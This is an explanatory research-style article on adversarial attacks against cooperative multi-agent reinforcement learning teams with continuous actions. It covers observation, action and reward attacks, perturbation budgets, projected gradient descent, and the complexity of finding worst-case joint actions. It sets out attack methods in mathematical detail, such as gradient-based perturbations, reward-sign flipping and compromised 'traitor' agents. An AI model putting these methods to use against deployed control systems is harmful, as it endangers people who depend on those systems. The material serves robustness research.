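# Adversarial attacks on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with continuous actions

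## Cooperative agents and the points where an attack enters

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error to maximize a shared reward. An adversarial attack deliberately changes what the agents observe, do or learn from, usually by a small amount, to lower that reward. Proposed uses include traffic management, power management and the control of unmanned aircraft, where a failure would have serious consequences. In many such uses, an action is a vector of real numbers, such as a torque for each motor, a voltage or a steering angle, rather than a choice from a list. Deep neural networks compute these vectors, and a small change to such a network's input can change its output greatly.

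One example is Ant, a simulated robot with a torso and four legs, each with two motorized joints. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) divides control of the robot among four agents, one per leg. At every time step, each agent sends two numbers between −1 and 1 to its motors, and the team earns reward mainly for forward speed. If an attacker adds a small error to the joint readings of one leg, that agent's network is unchanged, but it computes commands for a posture the leg does not have. The other three agents keep moving their legs as if the fourth were still coordinated with them, and the robot can slow down, veer off or turn over.

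### The formal model

The usual model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set S of states s, each a full description of the environment;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of possible actions, which in a continuous task is a region of real vectors;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the team takes the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s;
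- a team reward r(s, a);
- a set of observations, and a rule that gives agent i its own observation oᵢ of the state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The team tries to maximize its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … The process is partially observable because agents may not see all of s, and decentralized because each agent must choose its action from its own past observations and actions. For Ant, each Aᵢ is the square [−1, 1]², and the joint action is a vector of eight numbers.

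Papers on attacks often use "state" for what is called an "observation" in a Dec-POMDP. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses the two words interchangeably. The difference matters for an attack's physical effects because a false reading changes what the agent computes but not the robot's actual posture. The next state depends on that posture and on the action the agent then takes.

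### Actors, critics and three training methods

An actor is the network that maps an agent's observation to its action. A critic is the network that estimates the long-run team reward of a joint action:

Q(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

Most current methods follow a scheme called centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the critic can use the global state and the actions of all agents. After training, each agent runs only its actor, using its own observations. An attacker who obtains a copy of the critic can still use it to estimate which joint actions would hurt the team.

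Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. Each agent has an actor μᵢ that is deterministic: the same observation always yields the same real vector, apart from random noise that helps the agent explore during training. Each agent also has its own critic Qᵢ, which takes the actions of the whole team as input. Training moves the actor's parameters θᵢ in the direction

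E[ ∇θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

The second factor is the direction in which a small change to agent i's action would raise the critic's estimate, and the first factor converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. This method needs continuous actions because the critic has no such derivative over a list of discrete actions. The same derivative also helps an attacker, who only has to move the action in the opposite direction to lower the critic's estimate.

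FACMAC (factored multi-agent centralised policy gradients) keeps the deterministic actors but gives the team a single critic. The critic computes a utility for each agent from that agent's own history and action, and a mixing network combines the utilities into one team value. In the standard version, the team value never falls when one agent's utility rises. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the method does not need this restriction because the actor, not the local utility, selects the action.

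FACMAC also computes the gradient differently from MADDPG, which improves one agent's action while holding its teammates' actions at values stored from past experience. FACMAC takes every action from the current actors and improves them together. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward grows only along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the origin, neither agent gains by moving alone, so the separate gradients are zero, but the joint gradient points along the path. An attacker who perturbs agents one at a time can stall for the same reason.

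MAPPO comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021). It extends proximal policy optimization, a single-agent method that discourages large changes to a policy in any one update, to teams. Its actor is stochastic, so it outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. For continuous actions the distribution is commonly a Gaussian, with the mean given by the network and the spread by a further set of parameters. MAPPO's central network estimates the value V(s) of a state and serves only to reduce the variance of the training signal. Since V(s) does not take actions as input, it has no gradient with respect to them. To attack a MAPPO team through a critic, an attacker must first train a separate estimate of Q(s, a), the value of joint action a in state s.

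### Entry points

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on a single learning agent: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For cooperative teams, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on states, actions and rewards, partly because these are the elements an attacker can feasibly reach. It argues that a team has to withstand attacks on all three, since the attacker may choose whichever is weakest. In a team, an attacker can also capture one of the agents.

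An observation attack adds a perturbation δᵢ to agent i's observation oᵢ, so that its actor computes μᵢ(oᵢ + δᵢ). An attacker could do this through a faulty sensor or an insecure data link. The attacker cannot set the action directly and must find a perturbation that makes the actor output a harmful action.

An attack on actions changes the command on its way to the motor, from aᵢ to aᵢ + δᵢ, and leaves the sensor reading unchanged. The attacker must control the model's output, which is a stronger assumption than an attack on observations needs. This is the first point where the type of action space matters, because an attacker can change a torque slightly but can only replace a discrete action with another from the list. The agents whose observations or actions the attacker perturbs are the victim agents. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines the two kinds of attack, perturbing the observations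 first and then the resulting actions.

An attacker who compromises an agent replaces its whole policy and can make it take any action within the range of its motors. Its teammates keep their own networks and true readings, so the attack harms them only through the shared environment, as they respond to what the compromised agent does. In their StarCraft tests, Guo and colleagues call this agent a "traitor" and classify the attack as one on actions. They train the traitor to minimize the team's reward while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

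The last entry point is training. Guo and colleagues flip the sign of the largest rewards in each training episode, up to a chosen share k of all rewards. At k = 100 percent, the team would learn to minimize the reward it should maximize. The attacker needs access to the reward signal but no knowledge of the networks. An attacker can also falsify actions. MADDPG and FACMAC learn from stored records of observations, actions and rewards, so a false action in these records distorts the critic as a false reward does. After a successful attack, the attacker does not need to interfere again, because the team has learned a faulty policy.

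### Budgets, norms and access

An attacker who may change a reading arbitrarily can make almost any team fail, and such an attack would be easy to notice. Studies therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, three norms are common:

- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
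- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares;
- ℓ∞, the largest absolute value among the entries.

The same ε allows very different perturbations under different norms. If an observation has 16 entries, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 lets the attacker shift every entry by 0.02, for an ℓ1 size of 0.32 and an ℓ2 size of 0.08. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.02, the attacker could shift one entry by 0.02 or all sixteen by 0.00125 each. Pham and colleagues consider the ℓ1 budget harder for an attacker because all the entries share it, while an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each entry independently.

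The effect of a budget also depends on the units and on whether victims share it. For a motor command between −1 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows a shift of 2.5 percent of the full range, but the same number applied to an unscaled velocity could be trivial or enormous. Pham and colleagues give each victim agent its own budget and keep every perturbed reading within the range of values that the observation can take. Guo and colleagues define SAJA with one budget for the perturbation of the whole state and another for the actions. A budget shared among victims is stricter than a separate budget of the same size for each victim under ℓ1 or ℓ2, but the two are equivalent under ℓ∞.

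In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the victims' networks and can use them to compute exactly how an action responds to a change in the observation. A black-box attacker works without the parameters, either by querying the policy repeatedly or by training a substitute network and computing a perturbation against it that may also work on the real one. Training a traitor is also a black-box attack, since the attacker only needs to be able to run episodes with the rest of the team. A white-box attacker may have the actors but not the critic, or both networks but no model of the environment. SAJA uses the actors and the critic, whereas the attack by Pham and colleagues uses the actors and a model of the environment learned from recorded data.

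### Projected gradient descent

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the worst-case joint action: the one within reach that lowers the team's expected reward most. The standard tool is projected gradient descent. Let L(δ) be the quantity that the attacker wants to make small. For an attack on actions it can be Q(s, a + δ), and for an attack on observations it can be Q evaluated at the actions that the actors choose from the perturbed readings. Starting from some δ₀, the attacker repeats

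δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ − η∇L(δₖ) ),

where η is the step size and Π denotes projection, the return to the nearest point that the budget allows. When the perturbation enters through the observations, the gradient passes backwards through the critic and then through the actor, which is why the method needs white-box access or a substitute.

For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each entry to the interval from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it shortens a vector that is too long without changing its direction. For ℓ1, it moves all entries of a vector that is too long towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their absolute values sum to ε. Many implementations of the ℓ∞ attack use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so that every entry moves by the full step. With ε = 0.05 and a step of 0.02, an entry whose gradient keeps its sign goes from 0 to 0.02, then to 0.04, and then to 0.05, where projection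 stops it. The older fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε.

Guo and colleagues start the search from the unperturbed observation and run 20 steps in each phase of SAJA, while Pham and colleagues start from a random corner of the allowed region, with every entry at +ε or −ε. The starting point can affect the result because the problem is generally nonconvex, and the search may not find the worst case. In both versions, the attacker solves a new problem at every time step of the episode.

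### Test environments

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a flat world in which simple bodies move, push each other and sometimes exchange messages. Lowe and colleagues used it for tasks such as cooperative navigation, where the agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The task most relevant to attacks is predator-prey. In the cooperative version by Peng and colleagues, three slow predators chase one faster prey that follows a fixed rule, and the team receives a reward of 10 when a predator touches it. Each action is two real numbers. A larger version has six predators and two prey. Formats vary, and Pham and colleagues use a particle task with three agents, each with five action entries.

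Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which includes Ant, takes robots from a widely used physics simulator and divides their joints among agents. Every joint takes a command between −1 and 1. A body can be divided in several ways, so a researcher can vary the team size without changing the body or the joint action space. For example, HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints, can be a team of two agents with three joints each or six agents with one joint each.

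PettingZoo is a software library of many multi-agent tasks with a common interface, including a version of the particle tasks. Two of its other tasks have continuous actions. In Multiwalker, two-legged robots carry a long package together, and each robot controls four joints. In Waterworld, agents steer with a two-dimensional thrust to collect food and avoid poison.

Unlike the continuous tasks, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge has discrete actions. Each agent controls one unit in a battle and can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. The number of possible actions grows with the number of enemies, and one map has 64 enemies. Studies on StarCraft mostly report the share of battles won, while studies on the continuous tasks report total team reward, so their results cannot be compared directly. The benchmark is still relevant because Lin and colleagues used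 it for their 2020 attack, which several continuous methods build on.

| Environment and task | Agents | Action of one agent | Size of the joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle, predator-prey | 3 | 2 real numbers | 6 |
| Particle, predator-prey (larger) | 6 | 2 real numbers | 12 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Ant | 4 | 2 real numbers | 8 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 2 or 6 | 3 real numbers or 1 | 6 |
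| PettingZoo, Multiwalker | 3 by default | 4 real numbers | 12 |
| StarCraft, map with 64 enemies | 2 | 1 item from a list | 2 list choices |

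## Why the worst action is easier to find in some action spaces than in others

At each time step, the search for the worst-case joint action is a small optimization problem:

minimize Q(s, a) over all a in C,

where C is the set of joint actions within reach. If the attacker perturbs commands, C contains the clean joint action plus every change that the budget and the range of the motors allow. If the attacker has compromised one agent, C contains every action of that agent, combined with the unchanged actions of its teammates. The difficulty depends on the shape of C and on how Q varies over it.

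An attacker who solves this one-step problem separately at every step can miss a plan that pays off only later, because Q(s, a) estimates the return if the team behaves normally after a. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of SAJA. They prove that the one-step attack falls short of the best possible attack by a bounded amount, but the proof assumes that the critic's error is bounded for every state and joint action.

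A small example is useful for comparing the cases below. Two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1, and the critic is

Q = −(a₁ − a₂)².

The agents could be two robots carrying a beam that would be strained if their speeds differed. The clean joint action is (0, 0), where Q has its highest value, 0. Moving one agent to 1 lowers Q to −1. Moving both to 1 brings Q back to 0, because the actions match. Moving them to opposite ends, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), gives −4, the worst case. An attacker who considers each agent separately finds +1 and −1 equally harmful for each, and may pick +1 for both, which does no harm. Choosing the actions in turn works here, because once a₁ is 1, the most harmful a₂ is −1.

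### Finite lists of actions

If every agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the attacker can evaluate every joint action and keep the one with the lowest Q-value. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow et al., 2019) describes the same enumeration as a way to find an agent's best action. The method is exact and needs no gradient or assumption about the shape of Q. If the two agents in the example may choose only −1, 0 or 1, there are nine joint actions, and the lowest Q-value among them is −4.

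Finding the worst joint action by exhaustive search takes much more computation as the number of agents grows. If each agent has k actions, n agents have kⁿ joint actions. With ten actions each, five agents have 100,000 joint actions and ten agents have ten billion. An attacker with only m victims has to search the kᵐ joint actions of those victims.

The standard FACMAC critic avoids this growth. Its team value never falls when one agent's utility rises, so the team value is lowest when every agent's own utility is lowest. The attacker can therefore search each agent's list of actions separately, using k·n evaluations instead of kⁿ. However, this critic cannot represent the example, where agent 2's harmful action is −1 when a₁ is 1 and 1 when a₁ is −1, because separate utilities would give agent 2 the same worst action in both cases. The search finds the joint action with the lowest value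 according to the critic, which may not be the worst one for the team.

### Convex sets and concave critics

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Intervals, boxes and balls are convex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, like a bowl, and concave if its graph never falls below that segment, like a dome. Minimizing a convex function over a convex set is a convex problem, in which any local search that reaches a local minimum has found a global one.

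The attacker has this advantage only if Q is convex as well as C. Designers who want a tractable critic usually make Q concave in the action instead. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos et al., 2016) models −Q with a network that is convex in the action, so that the agent can find its best action by convex optimization. Linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, also produces a Q that is concave in the action. With a concave Q, any local maximum the agent finds is also the global maximum, but the attacker has to search the boundary of C for the minimum.

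A concave function over a box always reaches its minimum at a corner. Every point in the box is a weighted average of corners, and the function's value there is at least the same weighted average of the corner values. The example is concave, and its values at the four corners are 0, 0, −4 and −4. A box with d action entries has 2ᵈ corners. Ant has eight entries, so an attacker could find the exact worst case of a concave critic with only 256 evaluations. With 40 entries, there would be about 1.1 × 10¹² corners to check.

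Complexity theory describes this growth in general terms. A class of problems is NP-hard if a method that solved all its members in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would also do so for a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method. Suppose that Q is quadratic in the perturbation δ:

Q(s, a + δ) = Q(s, a) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient at the clean action and H the symmetric matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H measure the curvature of Q along its principal directions. Qiu and Yıldırım (2023), in *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs*, summarize what is known about minimizing such a function over a box. If no eigenvalue is negative, the function is convex and the problem is solvable in polynomial time. If H has a negative eigenvalue, as it does for a concave quadratic,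 the problem is NP-hard in general. Even approximating a local minimum is NP-hard.

An attacker or a tester can still bound the damage. Qiu and Yıldırım study relaxations, which replace the problem with a convex one whose minimum is never higher than the true one. After rescaling every entry to run from 0 to 1, the simpler of their two relaxations replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ and keeps only the condition

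max(0, xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) ≤ Xᵢⱼ ≤ min(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The result is a linear program, a problem with only linear expressions, which solvers handle efficiently. In the two-agent example, its minimum is exactly −4. In larger problems, the relaxation's minimum may be lower than any real joint action can reach, but no allowed attack can push the critic's value below it. Some special classes of problems have exact convex reformulations, and *A second-order cone representable class of nonconvex quadratic programs* (2025) looks for conditions that identify them.

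#### The effect of the norm

An ℓ2 budget makes a quadratic critic much easier to attack, because the attacker then minimizes a quadratic over a ball, which is the trust region subproblem from numerical optimization. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (Hsia and Sheu, 2013) reviews why this problem can be solved in polynomial time even when the quadratic is not convex.

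Let σ₁ ≤ σ₂ ≤ … ≤ σ_d be the eigenvalues of H, with σ₁ negative, and let gᵢ and δᵢ be the components of g and δ along the matching eigenvectors. The worst perturbation lies on the surface of the ball, and in the usual case it has the form

δᵢ = −gᵢ / (σᵢ + μ),

where the number μ is greater than −σ₁ and makes the length of δ equal to ε. In this range the length falls steadily as μ rises, so the attacker only has to search for one number, however many agents there are. If g is zero, the answer is even simpler: a step of length ε along the eigenvector of σ₁, in either direction. In the example, H has eigenvalues −4 and 0, and the eigenvector for −4 points along (1, −1). An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves the actions to about (0.35, −0.35), where Q is −0.5.

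The worst action is also easy to find under an ℓ1 budget, because the allowed region has only 2d corners and a concave function takes its lowest value at one of them. At each corner, the attacker uses the whole budget to change a single entry in one direction.

| Budget | Exact search for a concave quadratic Q | With 8 entries | With 40 entries | Lowest Q in the example, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
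| ℓ1 | evaluate 2d corners | 16 evaluations | 80 evaluations | −0.25 |
| ℓ2 | find eigenvectors and one number μ | polynomial time | polynomial time | −0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | evaluate 2ᵈ corners | 256 evaluations | about 1.1 × 10¹² evaluations | −1 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results assume that the budget stays inside the range of the motors. If the motors' limits cut through an ℓ2 ball, the attacker must minimize over the intersection of a ball and a box, which *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) describes as NP-hard again. The difficulty depends on how many limits the ball crosses. Hsia and Sheu show that the problem remains polynomial for any fixed number of linear limits, although the work grows exponentially with that number. Their method solves at most two ball problems with one limit and at most five with two. The search is therefore easy when the budget is small and the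 action is far from the limits, but it can be hard when many motors run close to full torque.

### The zero gradient at a trained action

The gradient ascent that trains MADDPG and FACMAC actors stops where the critic's gradient is zero or points beyond the motor's range. At a perfectly trained action inside that range, the attacker's projected gradient descent from δ = 0 therefore computes a zero gradient and returns the clean action, which may be the best joint action available to the team.

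In the example, the derivatives are −2(a₁ − a₂) and 2(a₁ − a₂), and both vanish at (0, 0). A small push off the diagonal is enough to escape. Each plain gradient step of size η multiplies the difference a₁ − a₂ by 1 + 4η, so with η = 0.1, a starting difference of 0.01 reaches its limit of 2 in 16 steps. A random starting point, like the one Pham and colleagues use, provides such a push. An attacker can also compute the direction of most negative curvature and step along it.

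In practice, the gradient is seldom exactly zero, because the actor network has limited capacity and training may end early. Partial observability also contributes, because the critic evaluates the full state, while the actor has to give the same action in every state that produces the same observation. Training brings the gradient close to zero on average over those states, but it can still be large in any one of them. When the best action lies at a limit, such as full torque, the gradient may point outwards, so the attacker immediately knows to move the action inwards.

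Where the gradient vanishes, small perturbations have very little effect, because the drop in Q depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the budget. In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower Q by at most 4ε², which is 4 for ε = 1 but only 0.04 for ε = 0.1. An attacker can't make such small changes to a discrete action.

### Critics that are neural networks

A general neural critic is neither convex nor concave in the action, and it can have many separate low points. To see what this does to a search, add a narrow dip to the example:

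Q = −(a₁ − a₂)² − 6 exp(−[(a₁ − 0.3)² + (a₂ − 0.3)²] / 0.02).

The lowest value is now −6, at (0.3, 0.3), where the two agents choose the same action. A grid with the three levels −1, 0 and 1 misses the dip because its nearest point is (0, 0), where the dip lowers Q by only 0.0007. The search therefore still returns −4. A grid with 21 levels, spaced 0.1 apart, finds the exact minimum after 441 evaluations because 0.3 happens to be one of its levels. If the dip were centered at (0.35, 0.35), the same grid would return about −4.7.

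The result of gradient descent depends on where it starts. At (0, 0), the dip creates a slope of about −0.02 in each entry. If each step moves every entry by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, the search reaches the bottom of the dip in three steps. From (0.05, −0.05), the same procedure goes to the corner (1, −1) and stops there with a value of −4. A small shift in the starting point helps an attacker escape a zero gradient, but in this example it leads the search away from the worst action.

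Searching a fine grid is impractical for larger teams. With 21 grid points per action entry, four agents with two entries each, as in Ant, would require 21⁸, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁰, evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, one time step would take about ten and a half hours. A FACMAC critic with separate utilities would require only 4 × 21², or 1,764, evaluations, but it could not represent every kind of coordination.

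#### Why the problem is hard in general

Most results on this question concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

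The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a group of units outputs 1 if the inputs satisfy it and 0 otherwise, and a final unit adds up these outputs. With n clauses, the total reaches n only if the inputs satisfy every clause. If Q is the negative of this total and each agent sets one input, deciding whether an attacker can lower Q to −n is the same as solving the logic problem. Katz and colleagues extend the proof to real-valued inputs between 0 and 1 by adding units and output conditions that keep each input close to 0 or 1.

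The version with inputs of 0 and 1 describes a team in which each agent has two discrete actions. With a neural critic, the worst joint action can therefore become hard to find in discrete teams too as the number of agents grows.

Later work refined the result. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) finds that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks with simple conditions on inputs and outputs. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a bound missing from the original argument for NP-completeness. The bound is needed because NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and a real number with endless digits could not be.

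#### Exact search with a mixed-integer program

Ryu and colleagues show how to find the best action of a ReLU critic exactly, and an attacker can find the worst one by reversing the objective. They write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one unit with input y and output z, and suppose that y can range from a negative value M⁻ to a positive value M⁺. The constraints are

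z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y − M⁻(1 − ζ), z ≤ M⁺ζ, with ζ equal to 0 or 1.

If ζ is 0, the constraints force z to be 0, and y cannot be positive. If ζ is 1, they force z to equal y, and y cannot be negative. Once every ζ is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program.

A ReLU version of the two-agent example is Q = −|a₁ − a₂|, which needs two units, one for a₁ − a₂ and one for a₂ − a₁. Of their four on-off patterns, two allow only equal actions and give Q = 0. The other two each have a minimum of −2, one at (1, −1) and the other at (−1, 1). Once the solver has checked all four patterns, it has proved that −2 is the lowest value of Q.

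With m units there are up to 2ᵐ patterns, so a critic with two hidden layers of 64 units could have about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Solvers avoid checking most of them by discarding whole groups that cannot contain a better answer, and Ryu and colleagues report that a solver often has a good action even when it runs out of time. Gradient search is faster but is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. Reluplex, the verification method of Katz and colleagues, also does much better than the worst case suggests. They used it to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, whereas earlier specialized tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

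A small budget can make the search easier. If no perturbation within the budget switches a unit on or off, the critic is linear over that region, and the signs of its gradient give the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget. As the budget grows, more units can switch, and the number of possible on/off patterns rises. The complexity results describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows, so they do not show that a particular attack on a small team with a small budget will be difficult.

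An exact search also finds the critic's mistakes. A dip such as the one at (0.3, 0.3) may be a real danger to the team, or it may be an error in a region rarely sampled during training. If it is an error, an exact search would choose an action that does little harm. An attacker therefore needs an accurate critic as well as a good optimizer.

### Two meanings of "nonconvex"

Papers on attacks often call the problem nonconvex without saying whether they mean the set of actions or the objective. In the examples so far, the set is a box or a ball, both convex, and the difficulty comes from the objective, Q. The set can also be nonconvex, as when an agent can either switch a generator off or run it at between 40 and 100 megawatts. Outputs of 0 and 60 megawatts are allowed, but their midpoint, 30, is not. The agent makes a discrete choice and then, if the generator is on, a continuous one.

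A nonconvex action set can make the worst action hard to find even when Q is linear. If a generator's output cannot lie between 0 and 40, a gradient step can still land in that gap, and projection then moves it to the nearest allowed value, which may be on the wrong side. An attacker can avoid this by running a separate continuous search for each combination of generators switched on or off, but ten generators have 1,024 combinations. A mixed-integer program can include the switches directly as whole-number variables. For attacks through observations, the set of actions that the attacker can induce may be nonconvex even if the perturbation budget is a simple box.

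A finite list of two or more actions is also nonconvex by this definition, because it doesn't contain the points between them. The contrast between "discrete" and "nonconvex" attacks is therefore misleading. Short lists are easy to search because the attacker can check every action.

### Whether continuity makes the attacker's task harder

When actions are continuous, an attacker cannot find the worst one by checking them all. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why earlier attacks on discrete agents do not carry over to this setting. In a discrete task, an attacker who observes only states, actions and rewards can gradually estimate the value of each action. The bound on the cost of one such attack contains the number of actions as a factor, so it is uninformative when that number is infinite.

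Luo and colleagues search for the worst action with a binary tree. The root covers the whole action range, and each split divides a region into two, each represented by one action. The attacker keeps a cautiously low estimate of the value in each region. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the half with the lower estimate, then tries the representative action of the region it reaches. After enough trials, it divides that region further. This works because nearby actions have similar values, so one trial also gives information about the actions around it. Luo and colleagues prove that the cost of this exploration grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Their attack targets a single agent during training, and a tree over a team's joint actions would have many more dimensions to divide.

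When actions are continuous, an attacker with access to a neural critic can compute the gradient of the critic's value with respect to every agent's action in one backward pass. Discrete actions have no such gradient, so an attacker targeting a large team may have to either enumerate a huge number of joint actions or use a heuristic search.

In some continuous problems, the worst action even has a formula. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, consider a robot in continuous time whose state changes as

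ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u,

where u is the action, a(x) the motion without any action, and B(x) the effect of the action on the state. The dynamics may be highly nonlinear in the state x, but they are linear in u apart from the fixed term a(x). Over a very short time, a disturbance ξ added to u changes the value V of the next state in proportion to ∇VᵀB(x)ξ, and the higher-order terms disappear. With z = B(x)ᵀ∇V, the worst disturbances are

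ξ = −α z / ‖z‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget α, and ξᵢ = −α sign(zᵢ) for an ℓ∞ budget α.

The attacker can calculate the worst disturbance from the formula without searching. The formula works even when the robot's action is already optimal. At that action, progress balances the penalty for effort, so the gradient is zero. But the reward in this model penalizes only the intended action u, not the disturbance, so the attacker can still work directly against progress. The formula depends on these assumptions and on knowing the dynamics and the value function. Over a longer time step, the curvature of the value function matters again. Lutter and colleagues used the formula to train single controllers that withstand disturbances, which they tested on two physical pendulum systems.

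### A comparison on a power system

An agent can be easy to attack even when the worst perturbation is hard to find exactly, because an attacker only needs one that is bad enough. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) compared discrete and continuous agents on the same task and found the continuous ones more vulnerable on most measures.

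The task, from a simulator of building energy use called CityLearn that is based on recorded data, is to charge and discharge one building's battery to reduce and smooth its electricity demand. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained one agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and 20 possible actions, from strong discharge to strong charge. They trained another with PPO and a continuous action, and a third with soft actor-critic (SAC), which works only with continuous actions. They then attacked the agents' observations with white-box projected gradient descent, trying to turn charging into discharging and vice versa.

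In the comparison of all three agents, the attack was small enough to be hard to detect. It could change most observations, which run from 0 to 1, by at most 0.03, and a few by less. The table shows how much the attack raised three costs, each measured relative to a building without a learned controller. "Ramping" measures sudden changes in demand.

| Increase caused by the attack | PPO, 20 actions | PPO, continuous | SAC, continuous |
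|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

Electricity consumption increased about four times as much for the continuous PPO agent as for the discrete one. The difference was much smaller for ramping, where SAC did better than the discrete agent. Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that a continuous action space is less robust regardless of the learning algorithm, which is too strong for ramping.

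With a budget of 0.05, the attack reversed the decision to charge or discharge in 95.7 percent of time steps for SAC and 26.1 percent for the discrete agent. Consumption rose to 1.24 for SAC and 0.96 for the discrete agent, where 1 is the level without a controller. SAC was also more vulnerable to a black-box attack through a substitute network, which cancelled its benefit with a budget of about 0.06, compared with about 0.13 for the discrete agent.

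This is likely because a discrete agent changes its action only when another option ranks above the current one, while a continuous output shifts with every small change in the observation. Even when the discrete action did change, the harm was often small. One attack altered about 99 percent of the discrete agent's actions but raised consumption only from 0.88 to 0.91, because switching to a neighboring action only slightly changed the amount of charging. Forcing the most harmful action at each step raised consumption to 3.27, but this required perturbations about ten times as large, which changed temperature readings by several degrees.

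The compared agents differ in more than their action spaces. The continuous PPO agent needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach similar consumption, and either difference could have affected its robustness. The SAC agent trained for as long as the discrete agent but with a different algorithm. The tables also give one result per agent for each measure and do not show how much results vary between training runs.

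The evidence is even less directly relevant to cooperative teams, because a single agent with a one-dimensional action has no teammates who could compensate for its errors or be misled by them, and the attacker has no joint action to coordinate. Dividing actions into levels may also reduce a team's performance more than it reduced that of this battery controller, which performed almost as well with 20 actions as SAC did. With 20 levels for each of its two motors, an Ant agent would choose among 400 actions, and Ryu and colleagues warn that the coarser grids typically used in high dimensions often make control unstable.

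No published experiment appears to compare attacks on discrete-action and continuous-action teams under matched conditions. MAPPO would suit such an experiment because it can train both discrete and continuous actors. Researchers could use it to train one team of each kind on the same robot, with the same reward function and amount of training, and then attack both teams with the same observation budget.

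## Perturbing continuous actions directly

The simplest attack on continuous actions needs only one gradient. Let g = ∇ₐQ(s, a) be the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the joint action. For a small perturbation δ,

Q(s, a + δ) ≈ Q(s, a) + gᵀδ,

and the perturbation that lowers the right-hand side most is

δ = −ε sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget, or δ = −ε g / ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget.

The predicted drop in Q is ε‖g‖₁ under the ℓ∞ budget and ε‖g‖₂ under the ℓ₂ budget. Suppose two agents control two motors each, with g = (0.4, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3) and ε = 0.05. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker adds (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) to the commands, so the predicted drop is 0.05. Some versions use the step δ = −αg instead, as Guo and colleagues do with α = 0.001 inside a robust training method. In the example, that step would change each command by at most 0.0004.

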